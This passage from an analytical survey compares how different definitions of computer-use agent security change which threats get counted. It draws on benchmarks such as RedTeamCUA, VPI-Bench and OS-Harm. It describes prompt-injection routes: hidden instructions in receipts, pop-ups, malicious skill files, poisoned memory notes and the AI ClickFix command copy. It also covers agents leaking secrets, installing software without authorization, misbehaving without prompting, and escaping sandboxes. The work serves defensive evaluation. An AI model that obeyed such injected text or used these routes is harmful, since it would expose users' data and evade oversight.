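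All four assistants revealed one user's secret to another in the main tests. The expense agent has a single user, so this attack would apply only if a colleague could also send it requests. The gateway would then admit the colleague as a legitimate user, and only separation inside the runtime could keep the first user's receipts private. Pirch and colleagues suggest keeping a separate session store and workspace for each person, and giving each tool only the part of the context it needs.

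## How the definition changes the threats that are found

Two analysts can study the same expense agent and list different threats because they started from different definitions. The table below applies four kinds of definition to ten threats:

- "Component" is the scheme of perception, brain and action used by Ada Chen and colleagues.
- "Session" is the signed-in session that Jones and colleagues analyze.
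- "Life cycle" is the framework of Zejian Chen and colleagues, which runs from training to maintenance.
- "Action boundary" is the line that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* draws between an untrusted model and protected resources.

"Unclear" means that the answer depends on something the definition leaves open.

| Threat to the expense claim | Component | Session | Life cycle | Action boundary |
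|---|---|---|---|---|
| A receipt contains a hidden instruction | Includes | Includes | Includes | Includes |
| A web page leads the agent to save a false note | Includes | Includes | Includes | Includes |
| The "Submit" button moves just before the click | Unclear | Includes | Includes | Unclear |
| The agent has Full Disk Access that it doesn't need | Excludes | Unclear | Includes | Includes |
| A file in a shared folder runs a command at start-up | Unclear | Unclear | Includes | Includes |
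| The user asks the agent to pad the claim | Includes | Excludes | Unclear | Unclear |
| The agent types $480 for a $48 receipt, with no attacker | Includes | Unclear | Includes | Unclear |
| Somebody planted a backdoor in the model during training | Includes | Excludes | Includes | Includes |
| A compromised runtime alters the screenshot | Includes | Excludes | Unclear | Unclear |
| A redesign of the expense site breaks the approval check | Excludes | Unclear | Includes | Includes |

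None of the papers grades these ten threats, so the verdicts are interpretations of their definitions, and another careful reader could reach different verdicts on some of them. Only the hidden instruction and the false note fall under all four definitions. Of the 40 verdicts, 23 are "includes", 5 are "excludes" and 12 are "unclear". Differences between the definitions come more often from what they don't specify than from deliberate exclusions.

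### The disputed cells

If an advertisement loads late and moves the "Submit" button, an agent that read the screen correctly may still click the wrong thing. Ada Chen and colleagues list misread buttons and slow responses as threats, but not a screen that changes after a correct reading. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* covers any prohibited action, whatever caused it. But a reference monitor that receives only a pair of coordinates may be unable to determine whether the policy prohibits the click.

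The component scheme does not cover excess disk access because it does not include permissions as a source, a component or a threat. Jones and colleagues assume a sandboxed browser or file system, which would remove most of the problem, yet they name inherited permissions as a root cause of one of their attacks. Their definition therefore leaves unclear whether excess disk access counts as a threat for an agent on an ordinary Mac.

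The command in the start-up file runs before the model has read anything. Ada Chen and colleagues list an agent's configuration as a source of intrinsic threats, but none of their 16 threats is code that runs without the model. Jones and colleagues assume an attacker who can control linked files but cannot compromise the agent platform. Here the attacker uses a file to compromise the platform, so the two assumptions conflict.

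The definitions differ most on the padded claim. Jones and colleagues exclude it because they assume a remote attacker. Zejian Chen and colleagues judge an agent by the user's goal and by the limits on its authority, and padding serves the goal without necessarily exceeding any permission. Under the action-boundary definition, the answer depends on who writes the policy, since a user can allow padding that an employer can forbid. The component scheme does count malicious users, although its example is a user who has the agent break into websites. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, treats misuse as a separate question. Refusing a harmful goal set by the agent's own user is a different ability from resisting a stranger's instruction.

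A mistyped total involves no attacker, but most of the session definition concerns a remote attacker. One of its seven risks, content harms, doesn't need an attacker, though it is debatable whether a wrong number on a form counts as a content harm. Under the action boundary, submitting a claim is permitted, so a wrong amount breaks no rule unless the policy compares the total with the receipts.

Jones and colleagues exclude the backdoor and the altered screenshot because they trust the model's weights and the agent platform. Two other definitions don't clearly include or exclude the altered screenshot. Zejian Chen and colleagues mention compromised tool output, but don't say whether the runtime's own screenshot function counts as a tool. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the screenshot's status depends on whether enforcement relies on the screenshot software. If it does, the software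 belongs to the trusted computing base, and the paper assumes that it works. Otherwise, the altered image is one more untrusted input.

A redesign can stop the approval check from recognizing the "Submit" button, but the component scheme has no category for the check or for changes made after release. Jones and colleagues list bypassed human review as a risk, but they attribute it to the agent not asking for approval because it mistakes a risky action for a safe one.

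### Three benchmarks and their definitions

A benchmark has to set the agent's environment and permissions, the attacker, and the measure of success, so it defines the system even if its makers never write down a definition.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) tests attacks that start on the web and do damage on the user's computer. VPI-Bench (Cao et al.) covers both agents with full access to a computer and agents confined to a browser. OS-Harm (Kuntz et al., 2025) covers misuse by the user, prompt injection and unprompted misbehavior. This account of OS-Harm draws mainly on *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026).

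| | RedTeamCUA | VPI-Bench | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A virtual Ubuntu desktop with copies of a file store, a forum and a chat service | Copies of shopping, travel, news, chat and email sites | A virtual desktop with a browser on the live web |
| Permissions | Files and commands, including some administrator commands | Files and commands in 219 cases; a browser and a Google Drive account in 87 | The virtual desktop and its apps |
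| Attacker | An outsider who can write only where users normally can | An outsider who controls a pop-up, message or email | The user, an outsider or nobody |
| Size | 864 cases | 306 cases | 150 labeled episodes |
| Measure of success | Scripts check the result; a language model judges attempts | Three language models vote on whether the agent attempted and completed the attack | A language model reads the record; people labeled the same episodes |

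### RedTeamCUA: where the test starts and who is watching

Liao and colleagues paired nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software recommended on a forum, with 24 harmful goals, and worded each pair in four ways. They tested each case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. In the main tests, the agent started on the page that contained the attack. The average attack success rates in 2025 were 66.2% against GPT-4o, 42.9% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator.

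Those models are outdated, but some of the benchmark's comparisons are still useful because they keep the model and the tasks the same. Liao and colleagues took 50 cases with especially high success rates and changed where the agent started. For Operator, they also changed what happened when it asked for confirmation.

| Agent | Starts on the page with the attack | Starts at the beginning of the task |
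|---|---|---|
| Operator, with a user who stops the attacks it flags | 46% | 10% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |

The difference between the two Operator rows can be attributed to the boundary, because one row includes an attentive user in the system and the other does not. Across the whole benchmark, Operator's rate was 7.6% with that user and 30.9% without. The attentive user is an idealization, however, and Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If real users stopped that share of the attacks that the ideal user stops, the rate would be about 28% (30.9 − 0.136 × 23.3). This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different prompts.

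The columns differ because agents often got lost before they reached the attack. An analysis that includes navigation therefore makes agents that navigate badly look safer. Poor navigation no longer protected newer models. On the same 50 cases, starting from the beginning, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 38 of 46 runs (83%) against Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 recognized the attack in 25 cases, and the attack succeeded in the other 25. That 50% can't be compared with the 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is an average over all 864 cases.

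*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) used a modified version of these tasks in October to test SA-CUA, an agent that places a trust boundary within the screen. The model that plans and acts sees only the regions that only the site's operator can change. On a forum, it would see the menus but not the posts. A second model sees the whole screen but can't act.

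Sometimes the planner needs a value from a hidden region, such as the name of a software package. A component that hasn't seen the value uses trusted sources to work out what it should be, and the system reveals the value only if the two match. An attacker can make the check fail, but can't get a value they chose past it.

With Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of the tasks and no attack succeeded. The earlier design by Foerster and colleagues, in which the planner never sees the screen, completed 18.5% of the same tasks with the same model, so most of that gap probably comes from where each design puts the boundary. The result assumes a well-meaning user and trusted sites that nobody has broken into, so it doesn't apply to the padded claim.

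### VPI-Bench: browser-only against full-computer agents

VPI-Bench seems to test the boundary directly, because some of its agents can use the whole computer and others can use only a browser. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model in both groups. The table gives the share of attacks it completed.

| Platform | Full computer | Browser only |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100.0% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% |
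| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

Weighted by number of cases, the rates are about 30% for the full computer and 75% for the browser. Taken at face value, these rates would mean an agent becomes easier to attack when it has fewer permissions.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The two groups faced different malicious tasks, since browser agents had to take files from Google Drive and full-computer agents from the disk. They also ran on different agent software and kinds of host. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to defenses built into Anthropic's computer-use software, which the browser framework lacked. The reversal on Messenger also suggests that no single cause explains the results.

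The user's task can matter more than any of this. On the email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 97% of the attacks when the user asked it to reply to messages, and 17% when the user asked for a summary. The malicious tasks involved actions such as sending email, which fits naturally with replying. The expense agent could also easily mistake a request to attach one more document for part of its job.

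A success rate also gives every harm the same weight. *Towards Capable and Secure Autonomous Computer-Use Agents (Student Abstract)* (Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano, 2026) divides agents in the same way and reports that in certain tasks, agents installed software without authorization every time. An analysis that covers only the browser could miss that harm.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) repeated a small part of VPI-Bench with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents attempted the attack in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and in 5 of 20 runs where the malicious text was part of the page's content. These models have also been superseded, but the results show how quickly the 2025 figures went out of date.

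### The same model in a browser and in a coding agent

Saban also tested the same models in two settings. In a browser, none of 140 hand-written attacks on multistep tasks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. In a coding agent, the attacker supplied a malicious "skill", a file of instructions that the agent loads at the start of a session. The most effective skill succeeded in 40 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 with GPT-5.4. Across all the skills tested, the average success rate was 33.3% with Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% with GPT-5.4.

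Saban concludes that safety training has concentrated on browsers and doesn't carry over to other settings. That may be right, but the browser and coding tests also differed in their attack texts, tasks and scoring (automatic detectors for the browser, a language model for coding). An agent also has more reason to follow a skill than a comment on a web page, because a skill's purpose is to give instructions. The experiment does show that a single figure for a model's "resistance to prompt injection" means little without the setting.

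The choice of agent software creates a similar problem. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) measures harm when the user's instructions are innocent. In one set of its results, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an average attack success rate of 62.4% alone, and 83.0% and 87.2% in two frameworks that paired it with an OpenAI model. The framework or the second model may have caused the increase.

Saban also suggests that earlier papers reported high rates because they used software to optimize the wording of the attacks. Four of the six papers Saban audited tested a model that is no longer available and didn't release the optimized text, so nobody can repeat their tests exactly. But this explanation doesn't fit RedTeamCUA well. Liao and colleagues used a fixed template, and it still worked on Opus 4.6 in half of the selected cases. Their attacks matched the user's task and the agent could run commands,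 which probably explains more of the difference.

### OS-Harm: who causes the harm, and what counts as evidence

OS-Harm has 50 labeled episodes in each of its three categories, all from one agent model. Human reviewers judged the agent's behavior unsafe in the following numbers:

| Category | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
| The user deliberately asks for something harmful | 41 of 50 |
| An outsider injects an instruction | 12 of 50 |
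| The agent misbehaves without prompting | 8 of 50 |

A definition that includes only outside attackers would keep 12 of these 61 unsafe episodes and discard the other 49, which came from users or the agent's own errors. These counts don't show that users are more dangerous than attackers, because the tasks differ and the designers chose the equal split between categories.

In November 2026, Setia and colleagues used the same episodes to test a different part of the definition, what counts as evidence of harm. They kept the judging model and the list of harms fixed and changed only what the judge could see. One judge read the record of the agent's actions and its final message. Another inspected the files and settings the agent left behind, without seeing the record.

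| Judge | Unsafe episodes found, of 61 | False alarms, of 86 safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the record | 41 | 6 |
| Inspects the computer | 39 | 14 |
| Either of the two | 47 | 15 |

Each judge missed harms that the other found. Eight harms appeared only in the record, because the agent had complied with a harmful instruction without changing the computer. Six appeared only on the computer. The human reviewers had worked from the record, which probably favored the judge that did the same. On browser tasks from another benchmark, where the researchers checked the real effects, reading the record revealed 5 of 22 harms and inspection revealed 21.

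An analyst who uses the component definition would examine the record, while one who uses the action boundary would examine the state of the computer. The two can differ. In the expense claim example, the record might read "attached the supporting document" when the file uploaded to the employer's site is the user's tax return.

### Eleven real attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* provides evidence from outside benchmarks by comparing eleven attacks on real products with five security principles. The counts in its summary table differ slightly from those in its descriptions of the individual cases.

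| Principle that failed | In the summary | In the case descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: data goes only where the policy allows | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege: a program has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation: the monitor checks every request | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance: nobody can corrupt the trusted computing base | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | 1 |

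The case descriptions also list a failure of least privilege for the attack on ChatGPT's memory, and failures of complete mediation and tamper resistance for AgentFlayer. In AgentFlayer, a ticket in a project-tracking system led the code editor Cursor to leak secrets. The description of the attack on Operator doesn't mention human error.

Information flow failed in all eleven cases, but that may partly reflect the paper's selection of cases. Ten of them come from one security researcher's blog, Embrace The Red, which often covers prompt injection and data theft. All eleven also involve an injected prompt, so an analyst using the component scheme could put every case under a single heading. Since neither label distinguishes the cases, the other four principles are more useful for comparing them. Of those four, least privilege failed most often under either count.

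All eleven attacks have an external attacker. The sample includes no harmful request by a user and no unprompted error, so it can't be used to estimate how often the five principles fail in those cases. The paper also finds failures of complete mediation, information flow and least privilege in the escape of OpenAI's agents from their sandboxes, which isn't one of the eleven attacks.

### Narrow and broad definitions

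A narrow definition covers one part of the agent or one kind of attack. Its advantage is that researchers can test it. They can give two models the same page and hidden text, count the failures, and repeat the test when a new model comes out. Operator's results with and without an attentive user are informative because little else changed.

However, a good result on a narrow test can lead people to apply it too widely. Someone who read only Saban's browser result might give Sonnet 4.6 a folder of downloaded skills. Saban addresses this by keeping the tests narrow and reporting a separate rate for each setting. This works for settings that researchers already know about, but it can't reveal a threat that arises between those settings.

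In AI ClickFix, one of the eleven attacks, a web page led an agent to copy a command from the browser into a terminal, where it ran. A browser test would record some clicks and copied text, while a terminal test would record a command from an agent that was allowed to run commands. An analyst needs both in view to see the attack, because it crossed the boundary between web content and system tools. *AgentHazard* (2026) similarly tests sequences of steps that each look acceptable but together cause harm. With the model Qwen3-Coder in Claude Code, 73.63% of the attacks succeeded.

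Broad definitions can include such threats, but no team can test everything they cover. RedTeamCUA uses 864 cases to test nine tasks on three web services. Testing each case with five permission settings, and with memory on and off, would take 8,640 cases, or 25,920 runs at three runs each. Those runs would still leave out software updates, malicious users and other websites. The life-cycle framework has the most "includes" verdicts in the table of ten threats, but it has no benchmark.

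However, evaluators don't have to test everything in a broad definition at once. They can use it to choose narrow tests and record which areas remain untested. Setia and colleagues' results offer some support for dividing the work. A single judge with both the record and access to the computer found 69% of the harms in OS-Harm, compared with 77% for the two separate judges together. The single judge made about half as many checks as the one that could only inspect the computer, apparently because it already had an account of what happened from the record. The difference in harms found is only about five episodes, but the drop in checking was large and consistent.

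Skilled analysts often notice an important threat whatever definition they use, but OpenAI's handling of the planted memories in ChatGPT suggests that the definition still affects what happens next.

The better approach is to define the system broadly when listing threats and narrowly when measuring them, and to publish the list with the measurements. Readers can then see that a 0% result covers one of the ten listed threats and that nobody has tested the other nine.

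### What a definition should state

The disputed cells and the benchmarks point to seven things an analyst should write down before listing threats. The last column gives one possible answer for the expense agent.

| What to state | What goes wrong without it | For the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| The parts inside the system | Nobody knows whether an altered screenshot counts | The model, the runtime, its tools, and the software that captures the screen and delivers clicks |
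| What the agent can reach | Two agents with very different access look the same | The user's files, the mailbox and every site signed in on the browser |
| Who or what may cause harm, and what each can write to | The analysis may drop misuse and error, as with 49 of the 61 unsafe episodes in OS-Harm | Senders of email, site owners, the user, and the agent itself with no attacker |
| What the analysis trusts, and who sets the policy | A padded claim is both allowed and forbidden | The operating system and the reference monitor; the employer sets the rules for claims |
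| What counts as a failure, and for whom | One tester counts obedience and another counts damage | Private data leaving the laptop, or a false claim reaching the employer; attempts recorded separately |
| The period covered | Planted notes and broken checks disappear from view | From installation through updates, including saved notes |
| What the human is expected to catch | The same agent scores 7.6% or 30.9% | The user reviews the final claim, and the analysis assumes that some errors get through |

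An analyst who can't fill in a row should write "unknown" rather than leave it blank, so that the next person knows where to look.
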